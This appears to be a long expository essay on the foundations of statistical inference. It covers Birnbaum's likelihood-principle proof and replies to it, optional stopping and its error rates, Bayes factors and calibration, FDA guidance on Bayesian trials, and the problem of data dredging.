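In *Evidential Meaning and Methods of Inference*, Gandenberger calls Birnbaum's proof valid and its premises intuitively compelling. Mayo replied in a comment on that post that the premises contradict each other if they make the proof valid, because they then require an unperformed experiment both to affect the evidence and not to affect it. Gandenberger later published a new proof designed to avoid influential responses to earlier proofs.

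In *Counting Experiments*, Livengood examines the Experimental Conditionality Principle, one of the new proof's two assumptions. To motivate the principle, Gandenberger describes a laboratory with two equally good thermometers and a worse one. John owns one of the good ones and always uses it. You and another colleague toss a coin for the other good one, and you win. You and John then get the same reading from indistinguishable samples, and it is barely statistically significant. John objects that your result isn't significant, because you might have had to use the worse thermometer.

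Almost everyone thinks John is wrong. The statistician Larry Wasserman agrees about such simple cases but denies that they justify a general principle. Gandenberger replies that the example only makes vivid the intuition that experiments nobody performed are irrelevant to the one that was performed. Livengood finds Wasserman's objection unsatisfying because it doesn't identify a difference between the thermometers and realistic cases.

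Livengood proposes such a difference. You presumably meant to measure a temperature with a good thermometer, and tossed the coin only to settle who got it. If so, you didn't perform a mixture experiment. If you had instead meant to let a coin choose the thermometer as part of the experiment, John would be right. This lets a frequentist reject the general principle, but it also implies that two people who used the same thermometer after the same toss could have different evidence merely because one had regarded the toss as part of the experiment. Mayo avoids that result by telling both to analyse the measurement they made.

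If Mayo's objection to Birnbaum's proof is correct, it could also undermine Gandenberger's new proof. Gandenberger's principle, like Birnbaum's, equates a result from a mixture of experiments with a result from one of the component experiments, and a frequentist can ask whether the same calculation applies to both results.

### A computer-checked theorem

Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) checked the mathematics in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* using Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They define a statistical procedure as anything that assigns outputs, such as p-values or posterior probabilities, to an experiment and its result. A procedure respects a principle if it gives equal outputs for any two results that the principle makes equivalent.

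For experiments with finitely many possible results and parameter values, a procedure provably respects conditionality if and only if it respects the likelihood principle. Respecting sufficiency is a weaker requirement if there are at least two parameter values. For example, a p-value based on the likelihood ratio respects sufficiency but neither conditionality nor the likelihood principle.

Their argument doesn't need sufficiency because their version of conditionality is stronger than the one Cox's example supports. It covers real coin flips and any other feature of the results whose probabilities don't depend on the parameter. Statisticians call such a feature ancillary.

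In one of their examples, a result x has probability 0.1 under the null hypothesis and 0.2 under its rival, while a result u from another experiment has probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The likelihoods are proportional, but the p-values are 0.1 and 0.2. To connect x with u, the proof places x in an invented larger experiment with two extra results. Conditioning on one ancillary feature of this larger experiment recovers the original one. Conditioning on a different ancillary feature gives a small experiment in which x has probability 1/15 under the null and 2/15 under the rival. A similar construction starting from u leads to the same small experiment. Each construction conditions twice, and anyone who accepts all four steps must treat x and u as equivalent.

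A frequentist can object before the chain is complete. Within the larger experiment, x has a p-value of 0.1 after conditioning on one feature and 0.067 after conditioning on the other, so nobody who measures evidence by p-values can regard both as equivalent to the original result. Peña and Berger accept that this is a real difficulty for frequentists, who have no apparent reason to prefer one ancillary feature to another. But Peña and Berger point out that Birnbaum needed only the weaker principle about 50–50 mixtures, together with sufficiency.

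The theorem proves that the likelihood principle follows if conditionality means that one procedure must give equal outputs to all the results it links. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether conditionality should mean this. They mention a proposal that conditioning refines the evidence in a result, which would make equality the wrong relation. The theorem also assumes a finite setting, so it doesn't cover the three-tails plan as stated, in which the tossing could go on indefinitely. It would cover a version with a maximum number of tosses and a finite list of values for θ.

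### Is the strong principle really about likelihood?

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, questions the conclusion of Birnbaum's proof without addressing the proof itself. Statisticians often call the likelihood principle "strong" when it applies to results from different experiments and "weak" when it applies to results from the same one. Vos argues that likelihood should be defined as a function of whole probability distributions instead of parameter values, and that the strong version then reduces to the weak one.

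The twelve-toss plan and the three-tails plan have different sets of possible results, so θ = 0.75 labels a different distribution under each. On Vos's definition, their likelihood functions apply to different objects and can't be proportional. Treating them as equivalent because they share the symbol θ is like treating 50 Canadian dollars as 50 US dollars because both are called "50 dollars".

Vos also shows that the two kinds of experiment have different natural scales. In the coin example, the slope of the log-likelihood at θ = 0.5 is 12 under both plans. Vos divides this slope by its standard deviation over repeated experiments and gets 1.7 for the twelve-toss plan and 2.4 for the three-tails plan. A frequentist would expect such a difference, but a defender of the likelihood principle would deny that the behaviour of repeated experiments belongs to the evidence.

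The currency comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a Canadian dollar and a US dollar have different values, while the claim that a coin lands heads three times in four is the same however long someone intends to toss it. Vos in effect allows for this reply by suggesting that "parameter principle" would be a better name for the principle, since its supporters think a shared parameter settles the question. That name clarifies the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the supporters are wrong to compare claims about the same coin.

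### Pratt's voltmeter

The statistician John Pratt made the best intuitive case against counting outcomes that didn't happen, using a story in the published discussion of Birnbaum's 1962 paper. An engineer measures the voltages of a random sample of electron tubes with a very accurate voltmeter. The readings run from 75 to 99 volts, with an average of 87 and a standard deviation of 4. A statistician uses a normal model to calculate a confidence interval for the average voltage of all such tubes.

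The statistician then visits the laboratory and sees that the voltmeter reads only up to 100 volts. Every reading was below 100, but the meter could not have measured a higher voltage, so the statistician decides that the analysis needs changing. The engineer explains that a second meter, which reads up to 1,000 volts, was available for any tube above 100. The statistician is relieved and keeps the original analysis. The next day the engineer calls to say that the second meter had been broken at the time. After learning that the engineer would not have waited for a repair, the statistician again calls for a new analysis. The engineer is astonished, because the second meter was never needed and every voltage in the sample would have been the same if it had worked.

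Under the likelihood principle, the engineer is right. No tube went off the scale, so the likelihood of any average voltage is the same whether or not the second meter worked. Birnbaum took this kind of case seriously. According to Mayo, he responded to Pratt's criticisms by hinting that a principle about irrelevant censoring might replace conditionality in his own argument.

An error statistician can answer with Mayo's distinction between other outcomes the actual experiment could have had and experiments that nobody performed. Cox's unused instrument belongs to an experiment nobody performed. The broken meter limited what the engineer's own experiment could have shown, because it would have recorded 101 and 150 volts identically.

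That limit makes little difference with these numbers. A reading of 100 is 3.25 standard deviations above the average, so if the sample is representative, fewer than 1 tube in 1,000 would go off the scale. The engineer would still know that such a tube was above 100 volts. The broken meter hardly reduced the chance of discovering a high average, so it would hardly change the severity of a claim about that average. The statistician in Pratt's story is right to check for a problem but makes too much of this one. If the engineer had thrown away every tube that went off the scale, both camps would need a new analysis, because discarding tubes changes the likelihoods too.

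This makes the story much less embarrassing, but the intuition behind it remains. Pratt's engineer thinks an unused meter should make no difference, and the error statistician can show only that the difference is very small. The statistician also had to ask what the engineer would have done if a tube had gone off the scale, and it seems odd for evidence about tubes to depend on that.

Livengood gives a case in which such a question may have no answer. Two pollsters work together to test whether support for a candidate differs from 50%. One plans to stop after 50 voters, the other after finding 19 supporters. The fiftieth voter is the nineteenth supporter, so both stop there. The p-value is 0.0595 under the first plan and 0.0427 under the second. Livengood suggests that the pollsters may have performed two experiments in the same place at the same time, much as some philosophers regard a statue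 and its clay as two objects.

Even if each pollster could have a different p-value, they still have to decide which to publish. An error statistician would want to know what they would have done if the fiftieth voter had supported someone else, while someone who accepts the likelihood principle would not need to ask. The question is about the procedure and not only about private intentions, but the pollsters may have no answer because they never discussed it.

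### What each premise commits a reader to

Someone who accepts both of Birnbaum's premises as he stated them has to treat the two coin results as the same evidence. P-values and severities then can't measure evidence, and stopping because the results looked good doesn't change the evidence, as long as the likelihoods are proportional. This person can still use frequentist methods for other purposes. As Gandenberger argues, the proof concerns what results mean as evidence, and it would take a further argument to show that scientists shouldn't use methods that treat equivalent results differently. Gandenberger thought that frequentist tests might be right for the search for the Higgs boson, where physicists seemed to have no reasonable basis for choosing priors.

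Accepting the principle also leaves open how to check the model. Birnbaum limited his argument to models whose adequacy was not in question. Fletcher (2013), in *Model Verification and the Likelihood Principle*, argues that supporters therefore face a dilemma. If the principle governs model checking, it rules out the tests scientists use when they have no specific alternative in mind. Otherwise, it doesn't account for how well scientists have checked the model on which their likelihoods depend. Fletcher concludes that the principle can't constrain every measure of evidence, though it may define one useful kind.

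Rejecting conditionality avoids Birnbaum's conclusion, but it means the crude instrument's reading can have a p-value of 0.26. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants a procedure with good average performance over both instruments, but not to Mayo, who puts probativeness before performance.

Rejecting sufficiency altogether also has drawbacks. The order of the heads in 12 planned tosses could then count as evidence about θ even if the tosses are certainly independent. (If they might not be, the order is useful for checking the model, but that is a different question.) Rejecting sufficiency also doesn't let someone who conditions on every ancillary feature avoid the likelihood principle, since such conditioning leads to the principle on its own.

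The most attractive position for an error statistician is to follow Cox on the two instruments and apply sufficiency only after fixing which experiment took place. They can then keep both p-values, 0.073 and 0.033, but must accept that the random choice of plan can change the evidence about a coin, even though the probability of choosing each plan doesn't depend on the coin's chance of heads. They also can't assess nine heads and three tails without asking how the researcher decided when to stop.

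## Judging data collected until the result looked good

Suppose two crews at the water plant each take 100 readings and get an average of 152. The first crew planned to take 100 readings from the start. The second tests its data after every ten readings and plans to stop as soon as the average differs significantly from 150, which happens at the tenth test. Deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far is called optional stopping. The two sets of readings have the same likelihoods, and both favour 153 over 150 by a factor of 4.5, but the crews' procedures have very different error rates.

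### How repeated looks raise the false-alarm rate

A single test at the 5% level, counting departures in both directions, gives a false alarm in 5% of samples if the mean is exactly 150. A crew that tests repeatedly has more chances of a false alarm. The medical statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the resulting rates in 1969. The table uses the figures in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* and adds the same calculation for five looks.

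| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one significant result if the null hypothesis is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Ten unrelated tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The rate here is only 19% because each test reuses the earlier readings, so a crew that gets no false alarm on one test will often get none on the next. Patra and Jha got a similar result when they simulated a two-group study with 100 looks and found false positives in 37.6% of runs.

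For a severe tester, the crew that kept testing has weaker evidence. If the mean were 150, the crew would have had about a 10% chance of finding a significantly high average by its tenth look. Its claim that the water is above 150 therefore passes with a severity of about 0.90, compared with 0.98 for the crew that planned 100 readings.

Error statisticians accept early stopping, provided that researchers who look repeatedly set a stricter standard at each look. Armitage was an expert on sequential trials, in which doctors check results as they arrive so that they can stop giving patients the worse treatment. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Under that rule, the average at the tenth look would have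 to be about 152.6, so 152 would not be enough.

With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is certain. The first 100 readings make up only 1% of the first 10,000, so they hardly affect whether the average of the larger sample is significant. Each time the sample grows a hundredfold, the crew therefore gets what is nearly a new 5% chance of a false alarm, and if it never stops collecting data, a false alarm will eventually occur.

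The same is true of any threshold, however strict. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* uses the law of the iterated logarithm to show that someone tossing a fair coin will eventually see a result five standard deviations from the expected one. However, the average number of tosses needed is infinite for any threshold of at least one standard deviation.

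Trying repeatedly until something works doesn't always raise the error rate. Mayo gives the example of someone who tries one key after another until a lock opens. A wrong key doesn't open the lock by chance, so the number of attempts doesn't make the result misleading.

### The stopping-rule principle

At a forum in 1959, the Bayesian statistician Leonard Savage argued that if significance levels have to change with the stopping rule, the problem is with significance levels. He developed the point in a 1963 paper with Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman. Under their stopping-rule principle, data have the same evidential meaning whether the researchers stopped because the results met some criterion or had planned that sample size from the start.

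The principle follows from the likelihood principle. The rule used by the crew that kept testing depended only on its readings, so the 100 readings determine its decision to stop. The rule therefore doesn't change the ratio between the probability of the readings given a mean of 150 and their probability given a mean of 153. The principle doesn't apply if the crew stops because of something outside the data, such as a tip from a colleague with a better thermometer. The decision to stop is then itself evidence about the temperature, and a Bayesian would take it into account.

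Savage also reported an argument from Barnard that a stopping rule is only an intention "locked up inside" the experimenter's head, where other people can't inspect it. Mayo replied that experimenters also choose the sample size and the hypothesis intentionally, yet nobody thinks this makes them irrelevant. Livengood finds this reply inadequate because a sample of 100 contains 100 readings whatever anyone intended, whereas a stopping rule, on Barnard's view, is only an intention.

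This argument is strongest for a crew that gets a significant result at its first look and stops, because it has done exactly what a crew that planned only ten readings would have done. But on Mayo's account, the significance level accumulates only until sampling stops, so both crews have a level of 5%. The crew that stopped at its tenth look had already run nine tests without a significant result, which others can check in its records. Intentions about future looks still affect the error rate of the whole plan, which is one reason medical researchers write their plans down.

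Each side can accuse the other of allowing cheating. The Bayesian I. J. Good joked that users of significance tests could cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. He meant that their methods make the conclusion depend on why the researcher stopped collecting data. Error statisticians reply that the cheating is in reporting a result found after many attempts as if it had come from one.

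### Armitage's reply

Armitage challenged Savage at the 1959 forum. He said that if someone deliberately stops once the data have departed far enough from a hypothesis, then "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." He also asked whether Bayesian methods had the same problem as significance tests.

If the average reading is 1.96 standard errors above 150, a Bayesian with a flat prior assigns a probability of 0.975 to the true mean being above 150, and the central 95% of the posterior just excludes 150. Both results hold whether the crew has taken 100 readings or a million. If the true mean is exactly 150, a crew that keeps taking readings until the 95% interval excludes 150 is certain to get such an interval eventually. Mayo notes that the Bayesians James Berger and Robert Wolpert admitted this.

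Savage replied with the case of two exact parameter values chosen in advance, such as 150 and 153, for which the universal bound holds under any stopping rule. His point is correct, but it didn't answer Armitage, who had asked about a parameter with a continuous range of values. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* calls the reply "a bit of sleight of hand".

The protection also weakens as the number of exact rivals grows. Mayo cites a 1963 result by Kerridge about several simple hypotheses with equal priors. With two hypotheses, the chance that the true one's probability ever falls to 0.05 or less is at most 1/19, about 5%. With eleven, the limit is 10/19, about 53%. Part of the reason is that the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/11, which is close to 0.05. If it started at 1/2 and its ten rivals shared the other half, the limit would still be 1/19.

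### Cornfield's answer

In 1966 the statistician Jerome Cornfield answered Armitage's objection by changing the prior. He argued that anyone worried about rejecting a true null hypothesis must think that "some possibility of its truth is being entertained", so the null should have a positive prior probability. A flat prior gives zero probability to the mean being exactly 150 or any other exact temperature.

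Suppose an engineer gives 150 a prior probability of 1/2. The other half goes to a bell curve centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Let z be the distance of the average from 150 in standard errors, and let g be the square of 3 degrees divided by the standard error. The Bayes factor against 150 is

$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+g}}\; e^{\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{g}{1+g}}.$$

As the sample grows, so does g. If z stays at 1.96, the exponential levels off at 6.8 while the fraction in front keeps shrinking. The table shows what happens when a crew stops with an average exactly 1.96 standard errors above 150. It also gives the ratios for 153 over 150 and for the best-fitting mean over 150.

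| Readings when the crew stops | Average (°F) | 153 over 150 | Best-fitting mean over 150 | Bayes factor against 150 | Posterior probability of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 151.96 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 150.20 | almost 0 | 6.8 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 150.02 | almost 0 | 6.8 | 0.023 | 0.98 |

All three results are significant at the 5% level, but after a million readings the engineer is 98% sure that the mean is 150. If the water were a few degrees too warm, the average of so many readings would almost certainly have been further from 150. A crew that waits a long time for significance therefore gets a Bayes factor that supports the null hypothesis.

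This is a good answer if the null hypothesis might be exactly true, as with a drug that does nothing. It suits the water plant less well, since nobody expects the mean to be exactly 150 degrees. Edwards, Lindman and Savage themselves thought that tests of a sharp null hypothesis were seldom appropriate unless the null deserved "special initial credence". Mayo adds that error statisticians don't have to think the null is probable to worry about optional stopping. They worry because the procedure would very often find an effect if there were none.

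An engineer without Cornfield's prior could instead reply that if a crew needs a million readings to reject 150, its best estimate is 150.02, so inferring that the water is slightly warmer than 150 is a very small mistake. This reply doesn't help with a crew that rejects 150 after only 100 readings, because its estimate could be wrong by two degrees.

### Fixed ratios, fitted ratios and Bayes factors

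Some likelihood ratios are safer than others under optional stopping. The safest compares two exact values chosen in advance, because it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Imagine that an engineer starts with one dollar. After each reading x, the engineer multiplies the money by f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₀ is the density of a reading if the mean is 150 and f₁ its density if the mean is 153. If the mean is 150, the average multiplier is

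$$\int f_0(x)\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx = \int f_1(x)\,dx = 1.$$

So on average each reading leaves the amount unchanged, and no rule for when to leave the game can raise the average above one dollar. Now suppose the engineer leaves on reaching 20 dollars. If this happened more than 1 time in 20, the average would exceed one dollar, which is impossible. With E_t for the amount after t readings, the general result is Ville's inequality:

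$$P_0\!\left(\sup_{t} E_t \ge k\right) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The chance that the ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however often anyone checks it. The same bound holds for any quantity that is never negative, starts at an average of at most 1 and isn't expected to rise at any step. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) use this property to define e-processes, which extend the idea beyond simple likelihood ratios.

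Ville's inequality limits how often optional stopping can mislead, but the error rate still depends on the stopping rule. If the true mean is 150, a crew that plans 100 readings has a 1.4% chance of getting a likelihood ratio of at least 8 in favor of 153. A crew that calculates the ratio after every reading and continues indefinitely until it reaches 8 has about a 10% chance of getting there. That is below the 12.5% maximum set by the inequality but about seven times the rate for the fixed plan, so a severe tester can still care which plan the crew followed.

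A ratio that always uses the best-fitting value has no such protection. It equals e^(z²/2), where z is the number of standard errors between the average and the null value, so it reaches 20 when z is about 2.45. A crew that keeps sampling will eventually reach that threshold, or any other. The gambling argument fails here because the engineer would choose the bet after seeing the reading.

Polson and colleagues compared the two ratios in 10,000 simulated runs with a fair coin. They stopped each run when the ratio reached 20, or after 500 tosses if it never did. With the fixed ratio, which compared a 0.65 chance of heads with 0.5, they wrongly rejected the fair coin in 4.2% of runs. With the fitted ratio, they did so in 22.5%. The fitted ratio is already 32 if the first five tosses are all heads or all tails, which happens 1 time in 16 with a fair coin.

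The fixed ratio offers this protection, but its ability to detect a bias depends on a good choice of rival. When the true chance of heads was 0.65, the ratio took an average of 68 tosses to reach 20. In another simulation, Polson and colleagues compared 0.8 with 0.5 when the true chance was 0.55. The coin was biased, but the ratio drifted towards favouring the fair-coin hypothesis and never reached the threshold in 500 runs of 300 tosses. The fitted ratio doesn't have this problem with small biases, because it always includes the value that fits best.

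A Bayes factor can behave like either of these. If the null hypothesis is simple and the researcher fixes the rival's prior weights in advance, Ville's inequality applies, because an average of fair games is also a fair game. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* illustrates this with a rival hypothesis that gives equal weight to every possible chance of heads. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, then continues until the number of heads is five standard deviations from its expected value. The p-value is then less than one in a million, yet the Bayes factor against the fair coin averages about 0.5.

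If the null hypothesis is composite, the protection against being misled may hold only on average over its prior weights, and optional stopping makes misleading results even more frequent in the cases where the protection fails. With 100 planned readings and a true mean of 150 degrees, the engineer who expected a successful repair to bring the water down to 140 was misled 60% of the time. If that engineer checked after every reading and stopped at a factor of 8, he or she would be misled nearly every time.

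### Calibration and its limits

In 2014 the psychologists Adam Sanborn and Thomas Hills argued that the guarantees for Bayes factors often don't apply to psychological research. They found that the stopping rule can greatly raise the chance of getting evidence in the direction a researcher wants when one hypothesis is composite, or when the truth is a mixture of the two hypotheses, as when an effect exists in only some people. They accepted that the Bayesian interpretation of the result is still correct.

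At the water plant, for example, suppose the managers want evidence that the repair worked, but the true mean is 150.5. They use Cornfield's approach with the 3-degree prior. With 100 readings, the Bayes factor in favour of 150 can't exceed 3.2, which is weaker than they want. With 1,000 readings, it reaches 8 in 15% of samples. With 10,000, they would almost certainly discover that the mean isn't 150. Managers who keep checking and stop at the first factor of 8 can therefore exploit the sample sizes at which the evidence is often misleading. Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this, because it limits false evidence against 150, not false evidence for it.

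Jeffrey Rouder, also a psychologist, defended optional stopping in a paper of the same year. He simulated many experiments and found that the posterior odds were calibrated with or without optional stopping, meaning that hypotheses with odds of 8 to 1 were true eight times as often as their rivals.

Bayes's theorem predicts this. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, eight in nine results with a factor of exactly 8 favour the true one, as with the crews that took 10 and 46 readings. A stopping rule determines which results end up in reports, but it doesn't change this proportion.

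Rouder's calibration concerns how often 150 is true among crews that report a certain Bayes factor, whereas Armitage's error rate is how often crews will report strong evidence against 150 when 150 is true. A method can be well calibrated and still mislead people most of the time when one particular temperature is true, as long as that temperature has a low prior probability.

Calibration also depends on the prior. In Rouder's simulations, the true effects came from the same prior that the analysis used. A researcher who picks a default prior for convenience has no particular reason to think that real effects follow it. In a 2021 paper, Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald varied Rouder's simulations and showed that calibration can break down with such priors.

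Suppose half the plants have a mean of 150 and the rest 150.5, but the engineers still use the 3-degree prior. Among crews that take 1,000 readings and get a Bayes factor of at least 8 for 150, about one in four are at plants with a mean of 150.5. If the prior were accurate, at most one in nine would be wrong. A bad prior can raise the error rate with a fixed sample size too, but optional stopping lets a crew stop when the bad prior helps it most.

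Some default priors cause a further problem because they depend on the sampling plan, as Jeffreys's prior does in the coin example. A researcher who hasn't decided when to stop collecting data can't say which prior to use. Bayesians whose priors express their own beliefs don't have this problem. Rouder's defence works well for them, but it is less convincing when the prior is a software default.

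### Medical trials with interim looks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell new medicines, has to judge trials in which researchers look at the data before the trial ends. Its nonbinding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), allows companies to base a trial's main conclusion on Bayesian methods.

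A typical Bayesian success criterion is that the posterior probability of a sufficiently large benefit must exceed some value c. In one approach, the company chooses c so that an ineffective drug would meet the criterion in no more than 2.5% of trials. The FDA suggests this for complex trials that change as results come in, and says it may also be useful when the prior contains no relevant information about the drug. If the trial includes interim looks, the company specifies a criterion for each look and can set these criteria to keep the error rate across all looks at 2.5%. For complicated designs, it estimates the error rate by simulating many trials.

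With a flat prior, normally distributed results and a single look at the data, c, the posterior probability that counts as success, is 97.5%. With ten equally spaced looks and the same c at each, McPherson's threshold implies that c has to be about 99.5%. The Bayesian calculation stays the same, but c depends on how many times the researchers planned to look.

The FDA also describes an approach in which the posterior probability can be interpreted directly. It is appropriate when the prior accurately summarises what people knew before the trial, often from earlier studies. For example, the company behind Rebyota, a treatment to prevent recurrent gut infections, combined data from its main trial with data from an earlier one. The FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

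If the FDA agrees, a company using this approach doesn't have to keep the ordinary false-alarm rate at 2.5%, but it still has to examine how the design would perform. It can simulate trials with true effects drawn from various plausible priors, including pessimistic ones, and calculate how many of the apparently successful trials involved a drug that worked. This resembles Rouder's test of calibration, but using several priors also addresses de Heide and Grünwald's concern. The FDA warns that the choice of prior matters more at an early interim look, when there is little data to outweigh it.

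Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that the FDA permits Bayesian methods but also wants explicit success criteria, carefully justified priors and an advance evaluation of how the design will perform. A company using these methods is therefore still expected to study how often its trial would go wrong, although the relevant rate may be an average over a prior instead of the false-alarm rate for an ineffective drug.

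This supports error control in planning and decision-making, which Royall never opposed, but it doesn't show that the stopping rule changes the evidence. Suppose two companies finish trials with identical data and, using a flat prior, both get a posterior probability of 98% that their drug works. The first planned to analyze its data once, while the second planned ten analyses and stopped at the tenth. With the thresholds above, only the first company's trial succeeds. Royall could accept this as a sensible policy for approving drugs and still say that the two companies have the same evidence, while Mayo would say that the first company's drug has passed a more severe test.

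## Judging a hypothesis that was found in the data

A crew that tests its readings again and again is searching for a sample size that gives a significant result. Researchers can also keep the sample fixed and search through hypotheses. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)*, Mayo imagines a drug company whose trial in a fatal lung disease has shown no benefit. The chief executive tells the analysts to "slice and dice" the data until something positive turns up. They look for a benefit among men, women and people with different employment histories, and then on different measures of lung function. Searching data for a hypothesis that fits and then presenting the fit as evidence for it is called data dredging.

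### Twenty subgroups and a useless drug

Suppose the drug does nothing, and the analysts divide the patients into 20 separate subgroups. In each subgroup they test for a difference between treated and untreated patients, in either direction, at the 5% level. The chance that all 20 tests avoid a false alarm is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the analysts ignore results that make the drug look harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

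Suppose that only subgroup 13 reaches the threshold, with a difference exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero. The data then favour the best-fitting effect over no effect by a likelihood ratio of 6.8, as with any result exactly at this threshold. A more significant result would have given a higher ratio. Looking at the other 19 subgroups doesn't change the ratio, because "this effect in subgroup 13 and none elsewhere" and "no effect anywhere" give the other results the same probabilities, which cancel.

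Severity does change, because a severe tester asks how likely the whole search was to produce a less impressive result if the drug had no effect in any subgroup. That probability is 0.36, compared with 0.95 if the analysts had planned to test only subgroup 13. The table shows how it depends on the number of subgroups.

| Subgroups searched | Chance of a result at the 5% level | Chance that a best-fitting effect is favoured by 8 or more | Chance that one is favoured by 32 or more | Severity of a result that just reaches the 5% level |
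|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 4% | 0.77 |
| 20 | 64% | 57% | 16% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 57% | 0.01 |

Choosing the effect size in advance helps only partly. It limits the chance of a misleading ratio of 8 to 2.1% in each subgroup, but the analysts still choose the subgroup after seeing the data, so with 20 subgroups the overall chance can reach 34%.

Error statisticians can allow for the search by setting a stricter standard for each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20 subgroups. To meet that threshold, a result must be about 3.02 standard errors from zero, where the likelihood ratio of the best-fitting effect to no effect is about 97. A likelihoodist would also consider 97 stronger evidence than 6.8, but would consider it equally strong after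 one test or 20.

### The rival that always fits

Barnard described the extreme version of this problem in a 1972 review of the book in which Hacking proposed rejecting a hypothesis only when some rival has much better support. Barnard objected that there is always such a rival, namely that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". After any sequence of 12 coin tosses, the hypothesis that the sequence was inevitable has 4,096 times the likelihood of the hypothesis that the coin is fair. It fits the data perfectly, as did the fixed set that matched the ticket machine's first run. I. J. Good came across hypotheses of this kind in his codebreaking work and called them "kinkera".

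*Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* quotes an example from Royall. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. The probability of this card is 1/52 with a normal deck and 1 with a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. The card therefore favours the trick deck by 52 to 1, well above Royall's benchmark of 32 for strong evidence. If the card had been the four of clubs, it would have favoured a deck of 52 fours of clubs just as strongly. A normal deck is certain to produce strong evidence for some trick deck, so the trick-deck hypothesis passes with a severity of zero.

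### Replies from likelihoodists and Bayesians

Royall accepts the result, though he agrees that it seems unfair. He again replies that evidence is not belief, and one card needn't overcome someone's initial doubts about a trick deck. He adds that the card is evidence for the trick deck compared with the normal one, and isn't evidence against the normal deck taken alone.

A Bayesian puts the doubt into the prior. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 1/2 to the drug having no effect in any of the 20 subgroups, and 1/2 to it working in exactly one, with an effect of 1.96 standard errors. Each subgroup is equally likely to be the one. If subgroup 13 shows a difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors and the others show none, the probability that the drug works in subgroup 13 rises from 2.5% to 23%, while the probability that it works nowhere rises from 50% to 68%. The Bayesian needn't know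 whether anyone searched, because the calculation includes the results from all 20 subgroups.

This works only if the Bayesian has all 20 results. Suppose a reader knows that the analysts searched 20 subgroups but learns only that at least one reached significance. That happens 64% of the time if the drug does nothing, and 81% of the time if it works in one subgroup as described. The report therefore favours an effect by a ratio of only 1.3. So likelihoodists and Bayesians can account for a selective report if they know about the selection and treat the report itself as the data. A reader who thinks subgroup 13 was the only one tested will calculate a ratio of 6.8.

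Michael Lew replies differently to Barnard's rival hypothesis. In *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, he argues, like Edwards, that likelihood ratios can only compare parameter values within one statistical model. The scale of a likelihood is arbitrary, and it is only certain to cancel from the ratio when both values belong to the same likelihood function. The usual model of coin tossing gives every toss the same chance of heads. After nine heads in 12 tosses, the best-supported chance is 0.75, and its likelihood is only 4.8 times that of a fair coin. "This exact sequence was inevitable" isn't a value of that parameter, so by Lew's argument the ratio of 4,096 is invalid.

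Lew's restriction removes the most absurd rivals, but it doesn't remove the trick deck. Anyone can write a model with 53 possible decks, one normal and 52 made of a single repeated card, and all 53 then belong to one likelihood function. The effects in the 20 subgroups are also parameters of an ordinary model. The restriction therefore doesn't help with the practical problem of data dredging.

### Mayo's answer

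Mayo grants that a low prior may block some dredged claims, but argues that the fault lies in the search, which makes the test less able to reveal an error whether or not the claim is plausible. If the drug does work in subgroup 13, the analysts are right, but "for the wrong reason", as Mayo puts it, because their method would probably have produced a similar conclusion even if the drug had no effect.

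Priors are also a weak safeguard in practice, because people are good at explaining results they have already seen. If the drug appears to help only women over 60, someone will soon suggest a hormonal explanation. The physician Ben Goldacre found that medical journals kept publishing trials in which researchers had changed the outcome they were measuring after seeing the data. Some journals defended the practice by saying they trusted their own judgement about when such changes were acceptable.

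In her main argument, Mayo compares two teams with the same hypothesis about subgroup 13. One team names the subgroup in advance and the other finds it by searching. Mayo thinks the first team deserves more credit. But because the hypothesis is the same, its prior should be the same too, and lowering it because of the search would be incoherent by Bayesian standards. The Bayesian Dennis Lindley asked why anyone's knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it.

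A Bayesian can answer that the first team probably had a reason for naming subgroup 13, which should raise the prior. But suppose the team drew 13 from a hat, and both teams publish all 20 results. The severities are still 0.95 and 0.36, even though the draw gave no information about the drug and readers have identical data from both teams. Mayo's distinction is hard to accept here. It is much more convincing when readers see only subgroup 13, because naming it in advance then guarantees that nobody selected it for its result.

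### When searching does no harm

Data used to construct a hypothesis can sometimes also support it, although many scientists follow a simpler rule that it can't. Mayo (2013), in *Surprising Facts about Surprising Facts*, calls this rule a common intuition and asks when and why such "double-counting" is a fault. At the water plant, the engineers use their average of 152 both to arrive at the claim that the water is above 150.04 degrees and to support it. This does no harm, because a method that always reports such a limit is wrong in no more than 2.5% of samples.

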